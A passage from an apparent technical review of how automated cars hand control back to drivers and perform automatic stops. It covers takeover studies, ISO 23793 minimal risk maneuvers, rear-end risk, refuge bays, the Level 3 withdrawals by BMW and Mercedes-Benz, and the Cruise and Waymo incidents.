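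In about 60% of the clips, the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light or sign. Wang and Zhou excluded these and analyzed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another vehicle. Among those that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases, and the median lead was 0.08 seconds. This lead is not a takeover time, because the cars had generally issued no request and the interval partly reflects how each system reacts to the driver's input.

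The situation often got worse after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next 5 seconds than in the previous 5. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

This does not necessarily mean that they braked too little. For a gap s and a closing speed c, Wang and Zhou show that the time to collision changes at the rate

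−1 + s × b / c²

where b is how much harder the driver brakes than the vehicle ahead. For a gap of 30 meters and a closing speed of 6 m/s, the time to collision is 5 seconds and starts to rise only when b exceeds 1.2 m/s². Yet a constant 0.6 m/s² is just enough to avoid contact. A driver who brakes at 1 m/s² more than the vehicle ahead will avoid a crash even though the time to collision falls at first.

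Drivers braked harder when they were closing in faster or had less time before a collision. A conflict counted as resolved when the car stopped closing in or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter of conflicts were unresolved after 5 seconds. Braking was usually brief, but steering activity stayed high for several seconds.

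Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as a very short time to collision or a sharp change of direction. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. The time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40% of these 323 cases, and drivers braked harder than 5 m/s² in 17%. Wang and Zhou selected the 749 takeovers for their extreme readings, so the percentages do not describe assisted driving in general.

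In 97 of the rapid approaches, the vehicle ahead was visible on video, but the logged data omitted it, showed it late or did not match the video. Some of these may have been silent failures that a supervising driver caught. It is impossible to confirm this from the logs, because they do not show what a factory system was tracking internally.

Wang and Zhou studied what prompts drivers to take over. They fitted a braking model to drivers' behavior after takeovers, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the second before each moment of assisted driving. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the simulated driver. Adding this comparison to a model that already included speed and distance improved its predictions only slightly.

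### What supervised driving can show about Level 3

A Level 2 driver is already supervising and usually decides when to take over, whereas a Level 3 driver may learn of the problem only from the request. Level 2 data therefore cannot show how long a Level 3 driver takes to respond, how a non-driving task affects the response, or how many drivers would miss a request. Wang and Zhou's dataset also contains only takeovers, so it would omit a driver who failed to notice a hazard that then passed.

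Such data can show which situations lead people to intervene on real roads and how they then brake. They also show that danger can increase after a takeover, even when the driver was meant to be supervising. A Level 3 driver who has just looked up probably needs at least as long as a supervising driver to bring a similar situation under control, unless the car has already slowed down. This supports measuring time budgets to the end of the maneuver rather than to the first touch of the brake.

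### Which simulator findings carry over

Absolute takeover times measured in simulators do not reliably match those in real cars. Eriksson's drivers took over faster on the road than in the simulator, but Pipkorn's were slower than many simulator drivers. The actions required to take over may affect takeover time as much as whether the car is real.

The long tail of takeover times also appears in both of these studies, and Liang and colleagues cite an on-road study of non-urgent takeovers by Rydström and colleagues (2022) as further evidence of it. A time budget based on the average driver would therefore be too short for some drivers on real roads too.

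Researchers have hardly tested whether the order of conditions holds. The best evidence that it does concerns posture and handheld objects. The long delays among people searching a bag on the back seat were measured on real roads, and the Volvo driver with her feet up fits the same pattern, though she is only one person.

The effect of longer time budgets is less certain. McDonald and colleagues (2019) reviewed mostly simulator studies and estimated that each extra second of time budget adds 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. At that rate, Pipkorn's 9 extra seconds would add 2.4 seconds, but the estimated increase was only 0.6 seconds, with a plausible range from −0.6 to 1.8. Drivers in most simulators could wait until the hazard was close and then simply brake. The Volvo drivers had less reason to wait because they had to press the buttons first.

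None of these real-car experiments isolated the effects of traffic, age or mental load, and none included sleeping drivers or an urgent takeover at motorway speed. The effect of speed also needs testing, as Pipkorn's cars went no faster than about 70 km/h. In Favaro and colleagues' simulator experiment with 40 people, the average maximum drift from the lane center after a takeover rose from 0.9 meters at 89 km/h to 2.0 meters at 105 km/h.

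Asking owners how their takeovers went would not fill these gaps. In Favaro's experiment, the car left its lane unintentionally in 69% of takeovers, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful.

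## Studies of the automatic stop

Researchers know much less about the automatic stop than about takeover times. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how fast drivers respond. Kröger and Brettin (2026) report in *Automated vehicles* that most publications on the minimal risk maneuver do not cover what happens after the car stops. The available evidence suggests that the danger depends mainly on how sharply the car brakes in front of other drivers and where it stops.

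### What triggers the maneuver

The main standard is ISO 23793. Its first part, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), lists three kinds of trigger for a minimal risk maneuver: a failure of the automation or the vehicle, the risk of leaving the operating limits, and a Level 3 driver who does not respond. The standard does not cover how a car should detect these events or decide to start the maneuver, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them.

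Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 causes and divided them into failures within the operating limits, arrival at those limits, and events the designers did not consider. The boundaries between these groups are debatable. For example, they count local fog as a failure within the limits, but a manufacturer could just as well define fog as a limit.

The cause of an automatic stop determines what the car can still do and whether it can continue later. A car stopped by rain may be able to continue once the rain passes, but a failed power supply must be repaired first. Under the ISO standard, a car that pauses briefly and can then continue within its limits has not performed a minimal risk maneuver. Once the maneuver has begun, the automation cannot return to normal driving by itself.

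### Types of stop and what each one needs

ISO says the aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, not as quickly as possible. The car may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in its lane. An early proposal for the standard, BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, listed five types of maneuver: stopping in a straight line, in the current lane, in an adjacent lane, on the shoulder or in a parking lane. The published version groups them into traffic lane stops and road shoulder stops. It sets detailed requirements only for the two simplest types and allows the type to change during the maneuver. The second part of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, which covers the shoulder stop, is listed as a committee draft.

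The standard gives general principles for choosing a type of maneuver but no algorithm. In practice, the choice depends first on which parts still work. The right-hand column below is inferred from what each maneuver involves and is not a list of ISO requirements.

| Maneuver | What the car does | What has to survive the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop (type 1) | Brakes without steering | Brakes and some view of the road ahead |
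| In-lane stop (type 2) | Brakes and follows the lane | Also steering and the sensors that locate the lane |
| Shoulder stop (type 3) | Brakes, steers and may change lanes | Also sensors to the side and rear, and usually the motor |
| Drive to an exit | Keeps driving, usually more slowly | Nearly everything, for several minutes |

Electrical power affects every row. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that power faults can make it impossible to keep driving safely. Brakes that close by default can still stop the car, but a manufacturer that wants the car to reach the shoulder after such a fault also needs a backup supply for the steering and sensors. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly says that the capabilities a Level 4 car must retain depend on whether it is expected to continue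 in a degraded state or only to stop.

A car that has lost its sensors can still brake, but it cannot detect whether braking is safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a stop made without analyzing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk maneuver, even if it ends safely. The ISO standard partly supports this view, since it includes detection requirements even for the straight stop. If a fault disables the automation entirely, any stop that follows counts as a failure mitigation strategy rather than a minimal risk maneuver.

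Stopping automatically without sensing the surroundings can be dangerous even on a straight road. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) examined a driverless vehicle that shields roadworks crews from traffic. The vehicle's emergency stop used no environment perception, and the listed hazards include drifting into the next lane at 0.4 meters per second. A passenger car that drifted at this rate while braking from 108 km/h at 4 m/s² would move 3 meters sideways, most of a lane's width, before it stopped.

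### Planning a stop in advance

A car can prepare for a fault by never driving into a position from which it could not stop. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a planner for city streets that does this. The planner works out a new path at short, regular intervals and commits the car only to the next short stretch of it.

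1. It proposes a motion for the next stretch.
2. It calculates where the car would come to rest if it braked fully after that stretch.
3. It estimates the closest position that the nearest object ahead could plausibly occupy, allowing for sensor error.
4. It accepts the motion only if the car would stop short of that position.

The condition in the last step is

o − s ≥ 0

where o is the object's closest plausible position and s is the car's stopping point, both measured along the path. Suppose that a car at 50 km/h replans every half second and can brake at 8 m/s². It is already committed to the next half second and is now planning the one after that. It will cover 14 meters in that full second and then need 12 meters to stop, so s is 26 meters. If the sensors place an object 30 meters ahead but could be wrong by 5 meters, o is only 25 meters, and the planner has to slow the car down.

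At an intersection, the planner also keeps enough distance to stop fully before the point of conflict, in case a hidden vehicle breaks the traffic rules. It drops this precaution once a vehicle comes into view and is clearly slowing down to give way.

This method protects the car from obstacles ahead but does not account for traffic behind, and it assumes that the brakes will work. Full braking can also be the wrong response. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) studied a car turning right across the path of another vehicle, where a sudden stop could leave it in the other vehicle's way. The paper derives the conditions under which stopping as quickly as possible is safe. A designer could compile a catalogue of maneuvers, each with conditions under which it is proven safe, and the car would choose its preferred maneuver from those whose conditions are met.

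### Braking in front of other drivers

The driver behind an automated car has no reason to expect it to stop on an open road. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated what might happen when a car driven remotely by a person loses its radio connection and brakes to a standstill. To the driver behind, this looks the same as a straight stop by an automated car.

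The study used drone recordings of a straight urban road with a speed limit of 50 km/h. It took about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another and simulated the front vehicle braking from each one. The follower began to brake after a fixed reaction time. In one version, it braked steadily at 3.41 m/s². In the other, a standard traffic model adjusted its braking to the gap and the difference in speed, up to the same maximum. The table gives the percentage of starting moments that led to a collision.

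| Follower's reaction time | Front car brakes at 3.41 m/s², steady follower | Same, traffic model | Front car brakes at 1.71 m/s², steady follower | Same, traffic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

Gentler braking helps a great deal, and simple mechanics explains why. Suppose that both cars start at speed v and the follower reacts after τ seconds. If both brake equally hard, they avoid a collision only if the gap between them is at least vτ. At 50 km/h and with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 21 meters. If the front car brakes only half as hard as the follower, the gap needed is

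g = aτ² / 2

where a is the follower's deceleration. With a deceleration of 3.41 m/s², this comes to 3.8 meters.

Better brakes would not solve the problem, because the condition in the first case does not depend on deceleration when both cars brake equally hard. Brettin and colleagues also simulated vehicles that were both able to brake at 6.5 m/s², using the traffic model and a reaction time of 1 second. The collision rate was 10.3%, slightly higher than the 8.7% at the lower deceleration.

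With gentler braking, the front car needs 57 meters instead of 28 to stop from 50 km/h. If its sensors show a clear lane ahead, it has room for the extra distance. If the sensors have failed, braking gently risks hitting something in front, while braking harder risks being hit from behind.

These percentages are not crash rates, because many of the starting moments come from the same pair of vehicles a fraction of a second apart, and the simulation does not include how often a car loses its connection with somebody close behind. Followers could not swerve, and their cars had no automatic emergency braking. The longest reaction times are also pessimistic for most people. Road designers use 2.5 seconds to allow for slow drivers, while people driving by hand often respond to a sudden event in about 1 second. With reaction times of 1 to 1.5 seconds, which better represent a typical alert driver,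 followers still collided in 8% to 47% of cases with the harder braking.

That harder braking is gentler than the 4 m/s² that Regulation 157 allows in a normal minimal risk maneuver, so staying within the limit does not by itself protect the car behind. But the recordings come from a single urban road, and drivers may keep different gaps on a motorway. Drone recordings of a motorway from the same research series could be used to repeat the test.

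### Standing on the road

A stationary car is a hazard for as long as it stays there, especially on fast roads. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 3.41 m/s², an approaching driver needs 63 meters to stop from 50 km/h but 207 meters from 108 km/h. On a motorway, that driver may not realize that the car is stationary until they have covered much of this distance, particularly at night or if a truck blocks the view.

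Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a motorway lane unsafe in most cases, even when it is the best option left. The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop beside a motorway. They consider stops on urban and rural roads less critical, because other vehicles are slower and drivers are more used to stationary cars. They based this ranking on judgment, and the risk levels in their diagrams are illustrative, not measured.

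The two researchers also worked through five of the causes on their list in brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. They concluded that the car could start the maneuver safely and reach a standstill in most of the sequences, but that in some it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond what it was designed to do. They also warned that traffic can change after the car has stopped, so even a car on the shoulder may not stay safe.

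A car that blocks a lane also causes congestion. If 3,000 vehicles per hour are using a two-lane carriageway and only 1,800 can pass when one lane is blocked, 300 vehicles are waiting after 15 minutes. At 7 meters per vehicle, they fill both lanes for about a kilometer, and the end of the queue is a new hazard for drivers who reach it at full speed. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses public records to document that stopped automated vehicles have also obstructed emergency services in cities.

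Better stopping places would reduce both problems. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) ranks stopping places by risk, following a British report. Designated parking areas are the safest, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks traffic is the most dangerous.

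The researchers propose two kinds of facility. An emergency refuge lane is a row of bays beyond the hard shoulder, so it leaves the shoulder free. A "safe harbor" is a parking area inside a motorway interchange, away from the traffic. To find out how long the bays must be, they had three owners drive their cars into a refuge lane with another car parked behind it, ten times each at 10, 20 and 30 km/h. From 30 km/h, the cars slowed at an average of 1.1 to 1.9 m/s² and needed bays of 12.4 to 12.9 meters, so the researchers recommend at least 13 meters.

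The experiment shows how much room a working car with a human driver needs. García and colleagues acknowledge that a car with damaged sensors could need more. Capacity is also a problem because a sudden storm can push many automated cars beyond their operating limits at once. The researchers expect these cars to move onto the shoulder and creep along it until they find a free bay. The difficulty would then be merging into a slow line of vehicles that are all driving in a degraded state. They found very little literature on designing such bays.

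### The people inside

Drivers who are not expecting an automatic stop tend to find it alarming. In the simulator study *What Just Happened?* (Cortez, Large and Burnett, 2021), 16 drivers took two uneventful trips in a Level 4 car, with ordinary takeovers. Nobody had told them that the car could make an automatic stop. On the third trip, they were absorbed in a game on a tablet when the car announced, "You are inattentive, a safe stop will begin in 5 seconds." It then changed lanes and stopped on the hard shoulder, with the driver's controls disabled.

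In interviews afterwards, several drivers described surprise, panic, frustration or anger. Some felt ready to drive and were annoyed that they could not correct the car's assessment of them. One driver gripped the steering wheel, believing this would show they were paying attention, and also expected an action such as pressing a pedal to give them back control. Most accepted the stop as the safest option once they understood the reason for it. Some said they would be more likely to intervene in light traffic, while others had not intervened because they thought it might make things worse.

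The interviews show how people interpret the maneuver, but not how often they would interrupt it or what would happen if they did. In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) addressed these questions through four successive studies. The first was a video survey of which maneuvers drivers prefer. The second compared allowing drivers to intervene with blocking them, and the third tested a head-up display to support their decisions. The last examined whether surrounding drivers could cope with the maneuver.

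In the four studies, drivers often wanted a different maneuver from the one the car performed, and this was the main reason they intervened. For instance, a driver who sees an open lane may prefer to steer around a problem and continue, while the car is programmed to stop. Karakaya concluded that targeted measures, such as showing drivers the traffic in neighboring lanes to help them decide, can reduce the risk of a collision in some circumstances.

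This suggests that neither allowing every intervention nor blocking them all is the best design. A driver who takes over and continues removes a stationary car from the road if the next lane is free, but if a truck is alongside, the same steering movement could cause a worse crash than the stop would have. Blocking is also hard to do completely. In the 56-participant simulator experiment on blocking, the pedals stopped working, but the steering wheel still turned with the maneuver, and drivers could override it only with considerable force.

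The rules allow both approaches. Under Regulation 157 the driver can take over at any point during the stop, whereas SAE permits a Level 4 system to refuse a takeover in order to reduce the risk of a crash, but does not specify when a refusal would be justified. Cortez's participants would probably have objected less if they had known about the maneuver beforehand, so explaining it when the driver first uses the system seems an easy improvement under either approach.

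### Stopping now or driving on to a better place

A car with a fault may have to choose between stopping at once in its lane and continuing to a safer place while partly disabled. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites work by Lee and colleagues (2024) showing that both the timing of the maneuver and the stopping strategy affect safety after a fault. The choice can be put as a comparison of risks over time. Driving on is better if

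D × t < (L − P) × W

where D is the risk per minute of driving on with the fault, t is the length of the drive in minutes, L and P are the risks per minute of standing in the lane and in the better place, and W is how many minutes the car will stand there.

Suppose a refuge lane is 1 kilometer away and the car can reach it in 2 minutes at 30 km/h. If a tow truck would take 30 minutes to arrive, driving on is the better choice unless its risk per minute is more than 15 times the extra risk per minute of standing in the lane instead of the refuge. If somebody in the car can drive it away after 1 minute, driving on is better only if its risk per minute is less than half that extra risk. A quick stop in the lane is therefore easier to defend when a capable driver is on board than when the car is empty or its occupant is unconscious.

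The formula simplifies by treating each risk as constant. The first minute in a live lane may be the most dangerous, because a queue that forms later slows approaching traffic, although it puts the drivers at its end at risk. A fault can also get worse during the drive, and the car might then lose its steering halfway across a lane, where it would be in more danger than if it had stopped immediately.

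Moving the car again after it has stopped carries further risks. In the Level 4 cars that Kröger and Brettin consider, a remote operator would decide whether to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or let it limp to a better place. The connection could drop during the move, or the faulty car could swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car may be confused when it starts to move. The operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks, and existing regulations give little guidance on how to choose.

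They propose restricting the operating limits so that a car drives itself only where a minimal risk maneuver could end at an acceptable level of risk. A manufacturer could, for example, exclude a stretch of motorway without a hard shoulder. This would avoid some of the worst stops, but at Level 3 every excluded stretch adds a planned takeover request.

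## What deployed cars and robotaxis have shown

Drivers have been able to lease or buy Level 3 cars since 2021, but Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW do not appear to have published how often those drivers missed a takeover request. More is known about driverless taxis, which must stop without a driver's help, mainly because some of their failures led to public accounts of what went wrong.

### Three cars that hand control back

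Honda was the first company to deploy a conditionally automated car. Its Traffic Jam Pilot drove a Legend sedan in congested traffic on Japanese expressways, and the company planned to lease out only 100 of the cars (Honda, 2021). The Japanese approval allowed the system to start below about 30 km/h and keep driving up to about 50 km/h. The driver could watch television on the navigation screen while the system drove.

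When the jam clears, the car asks the driver to take over. Indicator lights on the steering wheel, the screen and the glovebox turn from blue to blinking orange. If the driver does not respond, the alarm gets louder and the seat belt vibrates. The car then slows down with its hazard lights and horn on. It changes lanes to reach the shoulder if there is one, but it may also stop where it is. Throughout the drive, a camera checks which way the driver is facing, whether their eyes are open and whether they are moving.

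According to Honda's *Traffic Jam Pilot*, once the driver begins to operate the car, it switches to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance. UN Regulation 157 forbids this kind of automatic switch. Honda's approach gives drivers some help during the seconds when their control is poorest, but they may overestimate how much the car is still doing.

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for speeds up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) announced an update to 95 km/h, which existing cars received free. The driver could read a newspaper, work or watch a film. Self Drive News' *A system for conditionally automated driving can be ordered* reports that the driver has at most 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts an emergency stop. The car then brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It has duplicate steering, braking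 and electrical systems so that it can still hand over to the driver or stop after a fault.

If Drive Pilot waits the full 10 seconds at 95 km/h and then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers about 350 meters before it stops.

BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, an option for the 7 Series in Germany. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) describes visual and audible takeover requests, followed by a controlled stop if the driver does not respond. BMW presented Personal Pilot L3 as the first such system that also worked in the dark.

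| | Honda | Mercedes-Benz | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Japan, 2021 | Germany, 2022; California and Nevada, 2023 | Germany, 2024 |
| Top speed | About 50 km/h | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h; 64 km/h in the US | 60 km/h |
| Roads | Congested expressways | Motorways; approved highways in the US | Motorways with separated carriageways |
| Price | 11 million yen for the whole car, lease only | From 5,950 euros; $2,500 a year in the US | 6,000 euros at launch |

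Both systems had restrictions besides their speed limits. According to TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, Drive Pilot needed a vehicle in front, and in Germany the car also had to be in the right-hand lane and the temperature above 4°C. Edmunds' *First Drive* reported that in the United States the system worked only in daylight and dry weather, with clear lane markings and no emergency vehicles nearby. Edmunds' tester found it tricky to keep the system on. BMW's system did not work in rain, at roadworks or below 3°C.

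T3's *This level 3 autonomous driving system can do 59 mph* describes a test in Berlin in which Drive Pilot returned control whenever there was no car ahead to follow. When the car ahead has just turned off, the driver probably has a clear road and an easy takeover. Many takeover requests in everyday use were therefore likely much less dangerous than the blocked lanes in simulator experiments, and a high success rate among them would be little evidence of how well drivers handle emergencies.

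### Why BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdrew

Both German manufacturers dropped Level 3 from their revised flagship cars in 2026. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low for the company to make a profit, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). BMW replaced the option with a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. On the smaller iX3, that system costs 1,450 euros, about a quarter of the launch price of Personal Pilot L3.

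Mercedes-Benz gave a similar reason. Spokesman Tobias Mueller said that Drive Pilot offered customers little benefit and that a better system would follow in two or three years, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. The company also cited the difficulty of certifying a Level 3 system state by state in the US, WardsAuto reported.

The old computer was also a technical obstacle. *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* (auto motor und sport, 2026) reports that it had reached its limit at 95 km/h. Mercedes-Benz did not want to put a system it could no longer update into the revised S-Class.

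A third manufacturer, Stellantis, shelved its Level 3 program in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited consumer interest, according to S&P Global. Its analysts also blame liability, since the manufacturer is responsible while a Level 3 system is driving.

None of these companies said it withdrew because the handover was dangerous. That explanation comes from commentators. In 2021, for example, a writer at WardsAuto claimed that Honda's system worked only at low speeds because of the delay before a person takes back control. A late takeover is less dangerous at low speed, but the original version of Regulation 157 limited comparable systems to 60 km/h anyway, so the low speeds are not evidence of how worried the manufacturers were.

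In 2021, BMW postponed a planned Level 3 feature for its iX electric car because of safety concerns, according to Fortune (2021), which did not say whether these involved the handover to the driver.

The commercial reasons and the handover risk are also harder to separate than the companies have suggested. A manufacturer that is responsible for crashes will choose narrow operating limits and pay for duplicated brakes, steering and power. This makes the system expensive and rarely usable, which keeps demand low. The withdrawals are good evidence that the first Level 3 systems sold badly, but weak evidence either way about whether drivers took over safely, because a company has little to gain from announcing doubts about cars its customers still drive.

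### Skipped or postponed?

News reports disagree about what Mercedes-Benz will do next. *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, an article on the car site Motor1, says the company plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. It cites remarks by the technology chief, Jörg Burzer, to the magazine Road & Track, but the ones it quotes are about being too early and having to find out what customers want, not about giving up Level 3.

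The company's other statements point to a postponement. In January it said it was developing a new version for speeds up to 130 km/h. Its head of driver assistance, Georges Massing, said in June that it was not abandoning Level 3, and Burzer said in October that a new version could arrive in the next few years. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* collected these statements and concluded that the company had reordered its priorities. The article also reports that Burzer described Level 4 as the next big step, which he expects in private cars only after 2030. These remarks probably explain why others understood him to mean that Level 3 would never return.

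The postponement has no firm end date. In January, Mercedes-Benz's chief executive, Ola Källenius, expected Level 3 to return within two to three years. InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel* reports that the company insists on lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, for any Level 3 system. The revised S-Class went on sale without lidar, so a software update alone would not make it a Level 3 car.

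Post said that BMW would pursue higher levels of automation once it had a feasible business model, and the company was still developing the technology in November (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*).

### Level 3 in the United States, Japan and China

Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system in private cars in the United States, so its withdrawal left none in new models. Mercedes-Benz plans to offer its U.S. replacement nationwide in spring 2027. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that the new system allows hands-free driving on some highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h). American drivers will get more automation at higher speeds than before, but they will have to supervise it.

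Japan amended its vehicle law to allow Level 3 in April 2020, before Regulation 157 existed. Few Level 3 cars have come to market under the law. Honda stopped making the Legend within about a year of launching the car's Level 3 system.

In December 2025, China's industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 cars: a Changan for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and an Arcfox for roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Designated fleet operators were to run the cars in a trial, so the approvals did not put the feature on general sale. The ministry is also drafting mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, which are to include more training and information for users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

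### Why Google gave up the handover

Google made its decision before any of these cars went on sale, and gave its reasons in its self-driving car project's monthly report for October 2015. Three years earlier, it had lent automated Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. The employees signed a promise to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew that they were on camera.

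The volunteers liked the cars and found their commutes less tiring, but they broke their promise. One turned around at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for a laptop. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on makeup or used their phones, and that one had fallen asleep.

Google considered features to keep drivers engaged. It was also concerned that people who took back control might not understand the traffic around them well enough to make the right decision. It eventually chose to develop cars that need no human intervention.

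Google had told these volunteers to watch the road, so they were acting as Level 2 drivers. This makes the trial direct evidence of the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described, but only indirect evidence about Level 3. It still shows how much less ready to take over people become after a few uneventful trips.

Google published no counts of these lapses or of failed takeovers. It also had a commercial interest in the driverless approach, although it could have sold a motorway assistant much sooner. The trial is most useful for explaining why one company chose to pursue driverless cars.

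### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A driverless car has to decide when to stop and whether to move again. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before it stopped again.

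Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the technical causes. Their report, published in January 2024, makes it possible to reconstruct what the taxi did.

1. The taxi detected a collision and came to a stop.
2. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact from the side.
3. After a side impact, its programming called for it to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was.
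4. The taxi no longer recognized that there was a person in its way, so it started to pull over.

Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had been hit and would not have driven on without checking.

Moving out of traffic after a crash is usually sensible, but the software treated the risk of driving on to a better stopping place as small when it was enormous. Choosing a different place would not have helped. The taxi needed to stay still unless it could establish that moving was safe.

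Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a crash of this kind. As a result, some cars will now block a lane after minor collisions from which they could safely have pulled away. The change still seems worthwhile, because other drivers and the police can deal with the hazard of a blocked lane, whereas nobody outside the taxi could have stopped it from dragging the woman.

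The case also shows how much the public record can depend on a company's candor. Cruise's first crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration left out the dragging, so a database that relied on them would have recorded a pedestrian collision followed by a stop. Three weeks after the crash, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it considered that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports.

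### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and waited for replies from people who were too busy to answer. Waymo explained what happened three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

The taxis could already treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to continue. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. Its remote staff respond to these requests and suggest what the car should do, but the car still does the driving.

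On the day of the power cut, Waymo's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But so many of them sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited at junctions for a response, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and had its taxis pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in stages.

A simple calculation illustrates why remote help can fail so suddenly. If n cars are driving, each makes r requests per hour and each request takes an employee s seconds, the number of employees needed is at least

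k = n × r × s / 3600

Suppose that 1,000 cars each make one request per hour and that each request takes 30 seconds. Then k is 8.3, and a team of 20 can answer almost every request immediately. Now suppose that a power cut makes every car ask for help after each 5 minutes of driving. Keeping the queue from growing would take 100 employees, but the 20 on duty can answer only 40 requests per minute. Each car therefore gets an answer every 25 minutes, driving for 5 minutes and waiting for 20, so about 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

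The numbers are invented, and Waymo's taxis crossed many dark signals without requesting help. But the example shows that a team with more than twice the staff it normally needs can still leave most of a fleet stranded when one event affects every car. A Level 3 car avoids this problem because it has its own fallback user. The cars in a driverless fleet share a small staff, and the conditions that lead one car to request help, such as a storm or a power cut, tend to affect many others at once.

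More staff would help, but a company would have to pay them to wait for rare emergencies. Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The cars then have to be right more often without help, because the staff's checks may occasionally have prevented a mistake. A company could also set a time limit for each request, after which the car would leave the junction and park, but only if it could find a suitable place by itself.

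### The missing counts

The most useful figures for judging how well deployed cars hand over control or stop would be how many takeover requests they issue, how many of those the driver misses, and how many automatic stops follow, each divided by the distance driven with the automation on. No such set of figures appears to be public for Honda, Mercedes-Benz or BMW.

Level 3 cars in Japan should hold some data on takeovers. The country's safety standards require these cars to record when the system switches on and off, when it issues a takeover request and when the driver becomes unable to take over (Honda, 2020). The recorder must keep these data for six months or 2,500 events. The time between a request and the system switching off would show roughly how long the driver needed to resume control.

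A small fleet could have shown how often drivers need more than 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request. If each of Honda's 100 cars had issued two requests a week, the fleet would have produced 5,200 in six months. At the 0.3% rate used in the illustrative calculation based on simulator studies, about 15 responses would have been that slow. If none had been, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would have been about 0.06% (3 divided by the number of requests).

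Even complete counts of takeover requests would need careful interpretation. Handovers at the end of a traffic jam should be counted separately from those in front of a blocked lane. A system that works only behind another vehicle may issue many harmless requests, which would lower its share of missed requests and raise its number of requests per kilometer. The counts would also omit silent failures, in which the system fails without issuing a request.

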